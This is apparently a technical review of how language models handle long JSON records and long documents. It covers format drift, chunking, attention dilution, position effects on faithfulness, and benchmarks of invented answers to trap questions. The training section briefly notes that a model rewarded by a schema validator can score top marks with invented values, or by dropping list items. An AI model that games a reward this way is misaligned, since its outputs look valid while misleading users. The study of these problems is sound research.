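The study doesn't quite measure drift, because it varies the number of records but doesn't report errors by position in the output or track renamed fields. The decline was also uneven, with one model partly recovering between 32 and 48 records. Two larger models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, still placed nearly every value correctly at 96 records, so the structure doesn't break down at a fixed length.

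### Loose and exact demands

A long history can loosen a model's format even when the output itself is short. Ding and colleagues studied this with recordings of real coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long. They took the conversation up to a certain point, added an unrelated request, and compared the response with one that followed meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the study is about changes in the assistant's manner, such as a new willingness to name a favorite programming language. But it also includes four requests with different format demands. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 late in one session:

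| Request | Length compared with the response after filler | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no, in one word | 1.0× | None |
| Give one shell command with no preamble | 13.8× | Much longer output |
| Answer in one sentence | 0.8× | Content shifts toward the session's topic |
| Return the JSON object `{"status":"ok"}` | 1.0× | None |

The session changed the output only where the request left some freedom. That is reassuring about exact formats, but the test covered only one session, one model, and a JSON object with a single fixed value. A long record falls between the two kinds of request, because the schema fixes the field names but leaves the text inside the strings open. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if the pattern carries over, drift should appear first in the values and only later in the field names. For example, "9 March" might become "09/03", or short descriptions might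 grow into paragraphs.

The wider study also suggests that drift need not be gradual. Across 57 sessions, the change in manner was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward. This may not hold for format in long outputs, because the study measured manner over long inputs.

A short reminder of the desired behavior, placed just before the request, largely reversed the change in manner. On four other strict formats, the reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure worked just as well. So any short, orderly exchange near the request may help, regardless of its topic.

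### Smaller pieces and second attempts

The simplest remedy for a long record is to split its schema and ask for one part at a time. If a 24,400-token record is split into 28 pieces of about 870 tokens each, the compounding formula still gives a 9% chance that all 28 are valid on the first attempt, because the model generates just as many tokens. But the software then has to regenerate only the pieces that fail, which will be two or three on average. Repeating this until every piece is valid would take about 27,000 tokens in total, compared with about 280,000 if the software had to restart the whole record after each failure.

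Splitting should also stop a renamed field from spreading to other pieces. But each request has to include the document again, and a filing in *ExtractBench* averages about 140,000 input tokens. A list entry that straddles two parts of a document can also appear twice or not at all. *ExtractBench* suggests splitting as future work but doesn't test it, so how much it would help on real filings is unknown.

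The calculation assumes that retries are independent. If a model makes the same mistake each time, repeating the request doesn't help, and the retry needs to include the error message. *LitXBench* (2026), which tests extraction of experiments from scientific papers, returns validation errors to the model. Models averaged between 2.0 attempts (GPT-5.2) and 3.6 (Claude Haiku 4.5) when they wrote JSON, and between 1.5 and 2.6 when they wrote the records as program code, with similar accuracy.

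Another approach is to leave the formatting to a second model. *SLOT* (Shen et al., 2025) trains this second model to turn the first model's answer into JSON that fits a schema. The first model can then answer freely, and the method works even when its provider doesn't let customers retrain it.

But the formatter also writes one token at a time, so long records are as risky for it as for the first model. It can also put correct values in the wrong places. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this job by giving models every value and asking them only to arrange the values. Those models weren't specially trained as formatters, so a trained one may do better, but it would be unwise to assume that formatting is the easy half of the task.

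The same experiment suggests a simpler fix, avoiding deeply nested output. The researchers sorted the input records into the order of the desired output and had the model write each record separately with its full path, such as site, building, floor and room. A program can then assemble the hierarchy. With both changes, three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters solved all 48 new synthetic cases and all 48 cases built from real protein data. Sorting alone was enough for the two larger models. Sorting requires already extracted records, so the method suits the second stage of a pipeline better than the first reading of a document.

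### Training for format

Developers can also train the extracting model itself, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A schema validator is a convenient scorer because it is fast and exact.

Training a model on a validator's score has two weaknesses for long records. If nearly every attempt is invalid, an all-or-nothing score gives the model almost nothing to learn from, so the scorer has to give partial credit. A validator also can't check content, so the model can get the top score with invented values unless another part of the score penalizes them.

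Small models can learn the format. In *VAREX*, NuExtract 2.0, a 2-billion-parameter model trained specifically for extraction, never returned the schema in place of a record and got 90.8% of values exactly right. *STAGE* (2026) trained models to produce JSON from source text and tested the method on 75 political-advertising invoices with up to 392 line items each. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's schema compliance from 49.3% to 94.6% and its accuracy on the invoices' header fields from 30.7% to 50.6%.

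After training, Qwen3-4B returned valid records for invoices of every length, but it recovered fewer line items than the untrained version. This may be because a shorter list offers fewer chances to break the format, so training for validity can favor leaving items out.

### Newer models

By late 2026, most leading models rarely produced broken JSON on moderate tasks. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a recruitment benchmark from October, parsed 872 responses from each model. The share that yielded readable JSON was 98.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 98.4% for Claude Opus 5, 99.8% for Kimi K3 and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was only 34.2% for MiniMax-M3, although a simple text search found a clear verdict in all 872 of its responses. Each response was a verdict with an explanation, so these rates are weak evidence about records with hundreds of entries.

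Some models can now complete very wide schemas. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, from July 2026, includes 35 documents with schemas of more than 150 fields. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open model that wrote each record in a single pass, completed all 35 with an F1 of 87.8%, and the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed all 35 with an F1 of 90.3%. Many of these documents are tax forms, which may be easier than Contextual AI's filings because a blank field needs only a null. Several other systems scored below 50%, largely because they rejected the biggest schemas.

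Every model that writes the whole record in one pass scored below 10% on tables with more than a thousand rows, usually because it stopped early and left out most of the records. The two commercial models among them ran with the schema enforced. Under enforcement, a list that ends too soon can still be valid, so the failure shows up as missing entries instead of broken JSON. Zhang, Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they forced Gemma 4 12B to follow the correct nesting. The model no longer closed containers too early, but in most cases it then left out an entire top-level group.

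Coding agents can avoid the problem by writing a program that produces the record. A loop that adds a comma after each entry works for any number of entries, and the model doesn't have to generate more tokens for a longer list. In the July benchmark, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 87.8% on the tables with more than a thousand rows.

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on harder documents in November. One group of 22 documents, which come with their own rules for interpreting the data, averages about 5,500 values per record. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached an F1 of about 97% on this group, but produced flawless records for only 6 and 8 of the documents, respectively. Misread rules were a common cause of error across the benchmark. In one filing, an agent that missed a note saying that a later table replaces the earlier ones would get 308 of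 3,986 fields wrong while still producing valid JSON. The benchmark leaves out single-pass models because of their context and output limits, so it doesn't show how either model would do if it had to write all 5,500 values itself in one pass.

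## Why later parts of an output lose touch with the source

A record can stay correctly formatted to the end while its content gets worse. A common explanation is that the model's attention to the source document decreases as its own output grows. Attention is a specific calculation, and whether this explanation works depends on how that calculation is done.

### How attention divides its weight

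To choose the next token, a model gathers information from the tokens before it. At the newest position it computes a list of numbers known as a query, and compares it with a similar list, a key, at every earlier position. Each comparison gives a score s. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

```
weight on token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_n))
```

Attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token. The model does this in parallel units called heads, each with its own scores. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) explains that the model compares the query with the keys of both the original input and the generated text in the same calculation.

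*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies a small set of attention heads that copy information from the input to the output, and links their activity to whether a model stays faithful to the input or hallucinates. When Sam's software extracts a repair from Ana's email, heads like these would have to find "room 12" and copy it into the record.

Because the weights add up to 1, each new token of output competes with the document. If all the scores were equal, a document of D tokens would hold this share of the weight after t tokens of output:

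```
document's share = D / (D + t)
```

After a model writes 1,200 tokens from a 7,000-token document, the document still makes up 85% of the context. A 20-token instruction on its own would make up less than 2% after the same output. Dilution is therefore severe for short prompts and mild for long documents. For the model's own output to cause errors in a summary of a long document, the model would have to favor that output by much more than its share of the tokens.

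The clearest evidence of dilution comes from short prompts. *LaPA²* (2025) examined methods that steer GPT-2, a small early model, with a prefix that sets the sentiment or topic. Attention to the prefix shrank roughly in proportion to 1/(t + a constant), where t is the length of the generated text. As the text grew, it also followed the requested sentiment or topic less closely.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the effect inside small models. The experiment followed pairs of prompts, some differing by only one word, with the same human-written passage, so any remaining difference in the model's internal state had to come from the prompt. Beyond the first layers, the difference faded with the number of tokens t roughly as t^(−α), with α between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about 8% of what it was after 16. Raising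 the attention scores on the prompt to cancel the dilution stopped the fading early in training, which is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

But the passages in this experiment were Wikipedia text unrelated to the prompt, so the prompt was of little use to the models. A model that extracts records needs the document for every entry. Xiang also proves an upper limit on the prompt's influence, but the limit rises with the prompt's length and only matters when the text after the prompt is far longer than the prompt itself. In most extraction tasks, the prompt is longer than the output.

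### Faithfulness by position in a summary

The main study of where errors fall in long outputs, *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), tested four 2024 models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The models summarized Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, once in 100 to 200 words and once at up to 30% of the input's length.

A language model split each summary into atomic facts, which are single claims such as "the bridge opened in 1932". Another model, built to judge whether one text supports another, compared each fact with the source piece by piece and kept the highest score, from 0 to 1. The researchers then cut each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. With m1 to m5 for the five averages, they defined sensitivity as:

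```
sensitivity = 100 × ((m1 + m2 + m3 + m4) / 4 − m5)
```

A positive sensitivity means that the last part of a summary is less faithful than the rest. In the main results for long summaries of 8,000-token texts, Llama's faithfulness falls from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last, a sensitivity of 10.8. An appendix lists the same figures for GPT-4o mini and shows a smaller fall for Llama, from 0.74 to 0.67, with a sensitivity of 9.0. A second appendix table repeats these smaller figures for Llama, so the steeper fall probably belongs to GPT-4o mini. The last part is the least faithful in both versions of Llama's results.

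Llama also had positive sensitivity at every input length on scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed and on US government reports. Mistral was the exception, with zero or negative sensitivity on long summaries at six of the eight input lengths. Yang and colleagues also cite *From Single to Multi* (Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025), a study of multi-document summaries, as consistent with their findings.

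Long outputs often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs. The researchers excluded those summaries, so the scores don't reflect repetition, one of the more obvious problems with long outputs. The models also wrote much less than requested. For 7,000-token texts, the researchers requested 1,400 to 1,750 words, but average lengths ranged from 751 to 925.

### The end of a text or the length of it

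Yang and colleagues describe the drop as more severe in long summaries, but their full results are less clear. In the table below, the two sensitivity columns are averages over all eight input lengths. The last two columns compare short and long summaries of 7,000-token texts at about the same number of words from the start.

| Model | Sensitivity, short | Sensitivity, long | Last fifth of the short summary | Same stretch of the long summary |
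|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The long summaries of the 7,000-token texts were about three to five times as long as the short ones, but average sensitivity across the four models was slightly lower for the long summaries (6.1 versus 6.6). Mistral, the supposed exception, did decline in its short summaries at seven of the eight input lengths.

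The last two columns are harder to reconcile with the attention explanation. Llama's short summaries averaged 279 words, so their last fifth starts at about word 224. In its long summaries, which averaged 834 words, word 224 falls in the second fifth. If errors came from the amount of text already written, these two fifths should score about the same. In all four models, the last fifth of the short summaries scored lower, which suggests that being near the end matters more than being far from the start. The comparison is rough because it relies on average lengths and the fifths don't line up exactly, and the differences are small enough that some could be noise.

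Endings could be weak partly because models tend to finish a summary with a general remark about the subject's importance or legacy, which the source may not contain. The scoring could also exaggerate the problem. It compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that fairly sums up the whole article may lack support from any single piece.

Yang and colleagues checked whether summaries naturally become less faithful toward the end by comparing Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones from the same dataset. Llama's faithfulness scores fell below 0.6 in the final stretch, while the human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, so a weak ending isn't inherent in summarizing. The human summaries, though, are lists of highlights from the CNN and Daily Mail websites and have no concluding sentence. The comparison therefore can't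 show whether Llama's scores fell because the article had less influence on the later text or because Llama tends to write conclusions.

The model may also run out of things to report. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports evidence consistent with this in models that describe images. The researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area, or added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. They also left the model less to describe, so it would have run out of supported material sooner.

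### Two models are too few

To test the attention explanation, Yang and colleagues divided the input and output into blocks of 100 tokens and measured the average attention weights between these blocks and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences, while in Mistral all three were similar. They conclude that more attention to the generated text is associated with more hallucination.

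The two models compared also differ in their training data, training methods and much else, and any of those differences could account for both the attention pattern and the errors. The attention pattern could also be a result of writing a conclusion. A concluding sentence is about the text that came before it, so a model generating one may attend heavily to its own output. In that case, the conclusion would score badly regardless of the attention pattern.

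Average attention weights are also a poor measure of where information comes from. If a few heads copy from the source, they could keep doing so while the average shifts elsewhere. Many heads also put weight on the first token of the input regardless of what it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. That weight carries no information specific to the prompt, which is why Xiang calls attention weights an unreliable proxy for information flow.

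A better test would change the attention and see whether the errors change. *KVSmooth* (2026) attempts something like this in models that work with images. It reports a causal link between how widely attention is spread and how much hallucination grows over a long description, and it reduces hallucination by smoothing the keys and values during generation. Xiang mildly boosted the prompt's attention scores in text models. The models followed instructions better but also started to echo them in their output, and a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text. Neither experiment shows that attention explains the weak endings of document summaries, but both suggest that this can be tested.

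### Working in chunks

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies with Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000-token texts:

| Method | First four fifths, average | Last fifth | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarize in chunks, then merge (BooookScore) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Attend to fewer tokens (MInference) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Use a version trained for long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
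| Context-aware decoding (AdaCAD) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Chunking worked best. The software split each text into pieces of 2,048 tokens, had the model summarize each piece, and then had it merge the summaries in stages. The score for the last fifth of the summary rose from 0.64 to 0.75. Chunking shortens both the input and the output of each request, so this gain doesn't show that attention was the problem. It also changes what the end of the summary is likely to contain, since that part may now come from a summary of the article's final pages.

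AdaCAD made the first four fifths of the summaries more faithful but left the last fifth at 0.64, the same score as with no remedy. Sensitivity measures how uneven a summary's faithfulness is, so AdaCAD's score on it rose even though no part got worse. Averaged over all five parts, AdaCAD and chunking tie at 0.77.

AdaCAD's pattern is still informative because context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the document and favors the tokens that the document makes more likely. If the document has almost no influence on the last sentences, the two sets of predictions will be nearly the same and the method will have little to amplify. That would fit the attention explanation, but it would fit equally well if the model were writing a stock conclusion that it would write about any article.

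LongWriter's results are further evidence that length alone does not explain the drop at the end of an output. Its summaries averaged 3,291 words, about four times as many as standard Llama's, yet their drop was smaller. They scored lowest, at 0.63, in the fourth of five equal parts.

### From summaries to lists of records

The later entries in a list of records should stay closer to the source than the later parts of a summary. Summaries tend to put the main points first, so the end holds whatever is left. A list of 40 repairs has no concluding paragraph, and the fortieth repair is as definite as the first, with its own line in the document for the model to copy.

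The distance back to the source may even shrink. Suppose a document of D tokens lists its records in the same order as the output, which has T tokens. When the model is a fraction f of the way through, the passage it needs is this far back:

```
distance = (1 − f) × D + f × T
```

With an 8,000-token document and a 2,000-token output, the first entry is 8,000 tokens from its source and the last is 2,000. Later entries are closer to their sources whenever the output is shorter than the document. JSON can reverse this because it repeats every field name in every entry, which can make the output longer than the document. A dense one-page table could produce a record several times its length.

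Zhang and colleagues had models rearrange flat records into nested JSON. When the records were shuffled, a Qwen model omitted those in the first 20% of the input, which were furthest from the output, 4.3 times as often as the rest. A Gemma model omitted them 2.9 times as often. But the order of the records mattered more than their distance from the output. Across 24 cases with shuffled input, Qwen3.5 9B left out 110 records and put 111 under the wrong heading. Both counts fell to zero when the input was sorted to match the output, although the correct output was the same length. The growing output therefore can't have caused those errors. The model seems to have had trouble finding the next record in a jumbled list.

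Later entries can also be missing. In LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on documents of more than 50. Commercial models in the study often cut lists of records short on long documents. A check of faithfulness by position wouldn't detect these omissions, because it only assesses entries that are present.

In records, as in summaries, one error can lead to others. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that a wrong value can lead a model to fill in later fields to match the mistake. For example, a model that misreads "room 12" as "room 21" may then give the floor and contact person for room 21. The damage should be worst among fields that describe the same thing, and less likely to reach an unrelated repair thirty entries later.

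Chunking works better for lists than for summaries. A program can join the partial lists without a model rewriting them, and each page goes to the model only once, whereas splitting the schema means sending pages more than once. Problems arise when information in one chunk applies to another. If page 2 of a maintenance report gives the building's name and page 30 lists repairs, a model that sees only page 30 can't fill in the building. Either the model must be allowed to return null, or the software must carry the name forward. Similarly, if a note on the last page cancels an earlier repair, the model won't see that note when it processes the chunk containing the repair.

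No one appears to have published a repeat of the position-by-position study on 2026 models, or on structured extraction with models from any year. It would not be hard to run, because synthetic lists with exact gold answers already exist. Researchers could shuffle the records before creating each document, so that no position gets harder entries than another, and then compare lists of different lengths. If accuracy at entry 50 is the same in a list of 50 as in a list of 200, accuracy depends on how much text the model has already written. If it is lower in the shorter list, the problem is in how models finish their outputs.

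## Invented answers in question answering over long documents

Question answering lets researchers study long documents without long outputs. The answer to "What is the monthly rent?" takes a few words whether the lease has two pages or two hundred, so if a model invents more answers as the documents get longer, the length of its output can't be the cause. Researchers can also test for invention directly by asking about something that isn't in the documents.

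### Facts first, documents second

To be certain that an answer is absent from a real archive, someone would have to read every page. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this with a benchmark called RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). A program first fills a database with made-up companies, people, rents and dates. It then generates documents from the database using templates, without a language model, and varies the tone, the order of sections and the optional clauses. The questions and gold answers come from the same database.

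The documents are commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. They share one cast, so the agent who closes a lease is also the one who files the reports about it. The model receives the whole collection in its prompt, from 110 documents at 32,000 tokens (32K) to 637 at 200K. The questions have twelve levels:

| Levels | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Find a fact in one document | "What is the monthly rent?" |
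| 5–10 | Combine facts from several documents | "How many leases does Lessor X have?" |
| 11 | Recognize that an entity doesn't exist | The rent on a lease between two companies that appear nowhere |
| 12 | Recognize that a detail is absent | The pet deposit for a lease with no pet clause |

The names at level 11 come from the same pool as the real ones, so they look plausible. The only right answer is "Unknown" or something equivalent. RIKER has two narrow measures and a broad one that contains both:

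```
Grounding    = share of questions at levels 1–4 answered correctly
Fabrication  = share of questions at levels 11–12 answered wrongly
Faithfulness = share of questions at levels 1–4 and 11–12 answered correctly
             = w × Grounding + (1 − w) × (1 − Fabrication)
```

Here w is the share of levels 1–4 among the questions counted, and it has a large effect on the broad measure. In a later RIKER study, Llama 3.1 70B had a grounding score of 90% and a fabrication rate of 53%. That study used about equal numbers of ordinary and trap questions, which gives a faithfulness score of 68%. The original paper used five ordinary questions for every trap, and the same rates would give 83% with that mix. The two narrow measures are therefore safer to compare across studies.

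Roig leaves levels 5–10, the aggregation questions, out of all three measures because their errors have too many possible causes. If a landlord has nine leases and a model answers "eight", it may have missed a document or miscounted, and neither is an invention. But this also excludes level 8, which asks for lists such as all the lessees of one landlord and is RIKER's closest task to extraction. A model that added another landlord's lessees to the list would lose aggregation points without raising its fabrication rate.

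The fabrication rate also doesn't show where a wrong answer came from. When a model gives the rent on a nonexistent lease, it may have made up the number or taken it from a similar lease. The second error resembles grounded padding because the value appears in the documents but doesn't answer the question.

### The 172-billion-token study

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 open-weight models. All 35 were tested at a context length of 32K tokens, 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, on chips from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. The runs used 172 billion tokens in total, over 99% of them input.

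With 32K tokens of context, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Only seven models stayed below 10%. The median was 25.8%, and the worst model, Granite 4.0 H Tiny, fabricated answers 78% of the time. A model's family predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did.

These rates apply to trap questions, so they overstate how often a user would see an invented answer. If one in fifty of a company's questions has a false premise, a model with a 25% fabrication rate would invent answers to about 0.5% of all questions. But the rates also make the models look better, because they use whichever temperature turned out best for each model.

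Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen. At 0, the software always takes the most probable one. Developers often use 0 for factual work, but Roig argues against making this a rule, partly because some higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. This is weak evidence, because three of the four temperatures tested were above 0. If temperature made no difference, 0 would have the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, but it had the lowest rate in 47% of them.

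The stronger argument against temperature 0 is that models are more likely to get stuck in a loop until they reach the output limit. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the figures were 2.6% and 0.05%. In the original RIKER paper, aggregation questions caused most of the loops, and Qwen3-4B looped on 37% of aggregation questions at 200K. Models often list items before answering these questions, which makes them the most similar to long structured outputs.

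Hardware made little difference. At temperature 0, overall accuracy on Nvidia and AMD chips differed by less than one percentage point for the seven models in the main comparison. DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception, with a fabrication rate of 6.4% on Nvidia and 14.4% on AMD. Roig suspects that the two systems ran different versions of the software that serves the model.

### What longer documents change

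The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that some of the models reached at each length:

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
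| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

Fabrication typically rose modestly with length, although Roig describes the rise as steep, which is true of GLM 4.6. From 32K to 128K, the rate went up in 19 of 26 models and down in seven, with a median change of about four points. From 32K to 200K, it went up in all 11 models tested at 200K, by a median of about ten points. The differences between models at 32K were far larger than these changes.

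No model stayed below 10% at 200K, partly because of which models were tested at that length. The 11 models tested at that length included only two of the seven that were below 10% at 32K, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next. GLM 4.5, which was the best at both shorter lengths, doesn't support 200K.

Some of the drops in fabrication rate are not improvements. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell from 47% at 32K to 28% at 128K, but the model answered only 15% of the single-document questions correctly at 32K. A model that rarely produces a usable answer can have a low fabrication rate by accident.

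Qwen3-Next-80B looked like an exception in the original RIKER paper because its fabrication rate fell from 40.9% at 32K to 9.6% at 128K, before rising to 15.2% at 200K. Roig attributes the high rate at 32K to the small number of trap questions at that length. There were about 11, each asked eight times, so a single question that the model always got wrong would add about nine percentage points.

A retest with four sets of 150 trap questions gave a fabrication rate of 19.9%. The paper gives the length of the retest as 32K in one place and 128K in another, but its token totals average about 27,500 per question, which fits only the 32K collection. The retest therefore halved the anomaly but did not remove it. In the 172-billion-token study, the anomaly is gone and the rate rises slightly with length. The model's fabrication rate at 32K was 41%, 20% and 7% on the three sets of questions, although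 the last figure is for its best temperature.

Lewis (2026), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, extended the benchmark to 91 models in June and also found that hallucination changed less with length than retrieval did. GPT-5.4, a closed model, had an overall accuracy of 97.9% at 32K and about 95% at 200K when it reasoned before answering, and 88.7% at 32K when it did not. If about a third of the questions were traps, as the scores in the 172-billion-token study imply, an accuracy of 97.9% means a fabrication rate of at most about 6%.

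### Finding facts and declining to invent them

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them often. At a context length of 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had similar grounding scores, 91.5% and 90.2%, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. A benchmark with only answerable questions would give the two models nearly the same score.

A model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at the other because it has to decide whether to answer as well as what to answer. A model that always gives its best guess can have perfect grounding and still fabricate on every trap. Always responding "Unknown" would prevent fabrication but make the model useless. In the 172-billion-token study, Roig suggests that a low fabrication rate comes from specific training. This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare versions of a model with and without that training.

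An instruction can also make a model answer less often. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted made-up facts into Balzac's novels and asked 30 questions about each text, some about facts that weren't there. They ran each test twice, once with an added instruction to answer "Not mentioned" where appropriate and not to make anything up. These are the average results across all text lengths:

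| Model | Facts found | Facts found, with instruction | Traps handled correctly | Traps handled correctly, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The instruction barely affected Gemini or Claude. It made GPT-5 mini invent much less but also miss more facts, and this loss grew with the length of the text. At the model's 272K limit, the instruction lowered the share of facts it found from 89% to 72%. With the facts clustered near the middle of a text of that length, GPT-5 mini found none of them and handled every trap correctly, almost certainly because it answered "Not mentioned" throughout.

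Length alone had little effect here on how often the models invented answers. Without the instruction, each model's score on the traps at its maximum length (a million tokens for Gemini) was within about five points of its average.

### No inventions in 5,760 trap questions

By contrast, no model invented an answer in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which tested newer closed models on 5,760 questions about facts that the text never gave. The documents, again generated from templates, describe 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received up to 512K tokens of this material, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models received up to 128K.

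A model that declined every question would get the same score, as Eliav acknowledges. At 2K tokens that can't be the explanation, because the models answered nearly all the ordinary questions correctly. At greater lengths it may be part of it. The study also asked models to confirm false statements, such as a wrong diameter for a star. They rarely agreed, but as the text grew they increasingly declined to answer instead of correcting the error:

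| Model | 2K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |

Declining is usually less harmful than inventing, but in extraction it would produce omissions.

The zero result can't be due only to newer models, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both this study and the Balzac one, where it mishandled about 17% of the traps. Differences between the tasks could explain the gap. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili required 30 answers at once in a numbered list, and their prompt without the extra instruction told models to infer an answer when the text didn't give one explicitly. Eliav asked one question per request.

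Models may also be more likely to invent an answer when the text contains similar facts they could borrow. In RIKER, a model asked for a missing pet deposit can see pet deposits in other leases. In Eliav's text, each type of entry has a fixed set of attributes, so a missing fact is probably one that no entry of that type contains, and the model has nothing obvious to borrow. Record extraction is usually more like RIKER, as when one of forty similar entries lacks a date and the others have one.

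Eliav also presented the same facts in four ways: plain text, Markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points), prose and tables. Up to 64K tokens, the choice made almost no difference to how well models found facts. Beyond that it sometimes mattered a lot, but no layout was consistently best:

| Model and nominal length | Plain text | Markdown | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128K | 38% | 82% | 87% | 87% |
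| Claude Sonnet 5, 256K | 85% | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512K | 87% | 67% | 67% | 82% |

The layouts also differ in length. At the largest setting, the plain version has 374,000 tokens and the table version has 512,000. The shorter length may have helped plain text in the last row, but it can't explain the first row, where the shortest version did worst. Some of the difference for Sonnet 5 at 512K comes from the model declining to answer, which accounts for three in four of its wrong answers with Markdown. Each cell is based on 20 questions asked three times, so small differences mean little. A developer who converts PDFs to text before extraction has good reason to test more than one layout on the model they plan to use.

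### Template documents and commercial partners

Roig notes that RIKER's template documents lack the scanning errors, contradictory sources and specialist jargon found in real ones. Roig argues that a system that fails on them will also fail on real documents, but that a system that succeeds on them may still fail on real ones. False premises are also more ambiguous in real questions. Someone who asks about "Smyth Holdings" may mean Smith Holdings, and a model that answers for Smith could be helpful, especially if it points out the difference.

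The method gives repeatable results. On four separately generated 128K collections, the accuracy of the two best models varied by only 1.5 points. But all four used the same templates, so this doesn't show that the results would carry over to medical records or legal filings.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. Signal65, an industry research firm, donated computing for both of Roig's papers and then published Lewis's update in partnership with Kamiwaza, so none of the three is an independent replication. Neither company makes the models in the ranking, which limits their incentive to favor one, but both benefit if businesses adopt the benchmark. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and created all the tables in both papers, with human review. Some figures conflict. For example, GLM-4.6's accuracy at 200K is 34.3% in one of the original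 paper's tables but 26.6% in its discussion.

### From questions to records

Questions and schemas can both assume facts that the document doesn't contain. "When does Ana want the lamps?" assumes that she gave a date, and so does a required `due_date` field that must hold a string. A model's fabrication rate on questions is therefore a reasonable first guess at how it will treat a field whose value is missing from the document, but a single record can have many such fields. If a model invents a value for 5% of absent facts, a record with 40 of them will contain two invented values on average.

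Short answers also avoid most of the failures specific to long outputs, because they have no earlier entries to copy a mistake from, no list to pad and little room for the format to drift. A model that passes every trap question could still add an invented item, such as a projector bulb, to a list of requests.

Extraction also involves more instructions. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as words to include or avoid. With 10 rules, models followed all of them in 59% to 94% of essays. With 80 rules, the best model followed all of them in 2% of essays. A schema's rules are more repetitive and probably easier to follow, but a model filling 369 fields may be more likely to miss a separate instruction not to guess.

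The largest difference may be that prose lets a model decline by rejecting the premise of a question in its own words, which a required field may not allow. In *PhantomFill* (2026), GPT-5.5 was asked to describe the reaction to a post with no visible replies. It declined in 98% of trials when the question was in prose, but invented a reaction in every trial when the output had a required field for one.

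## Fields and list lengths the document cannot fill

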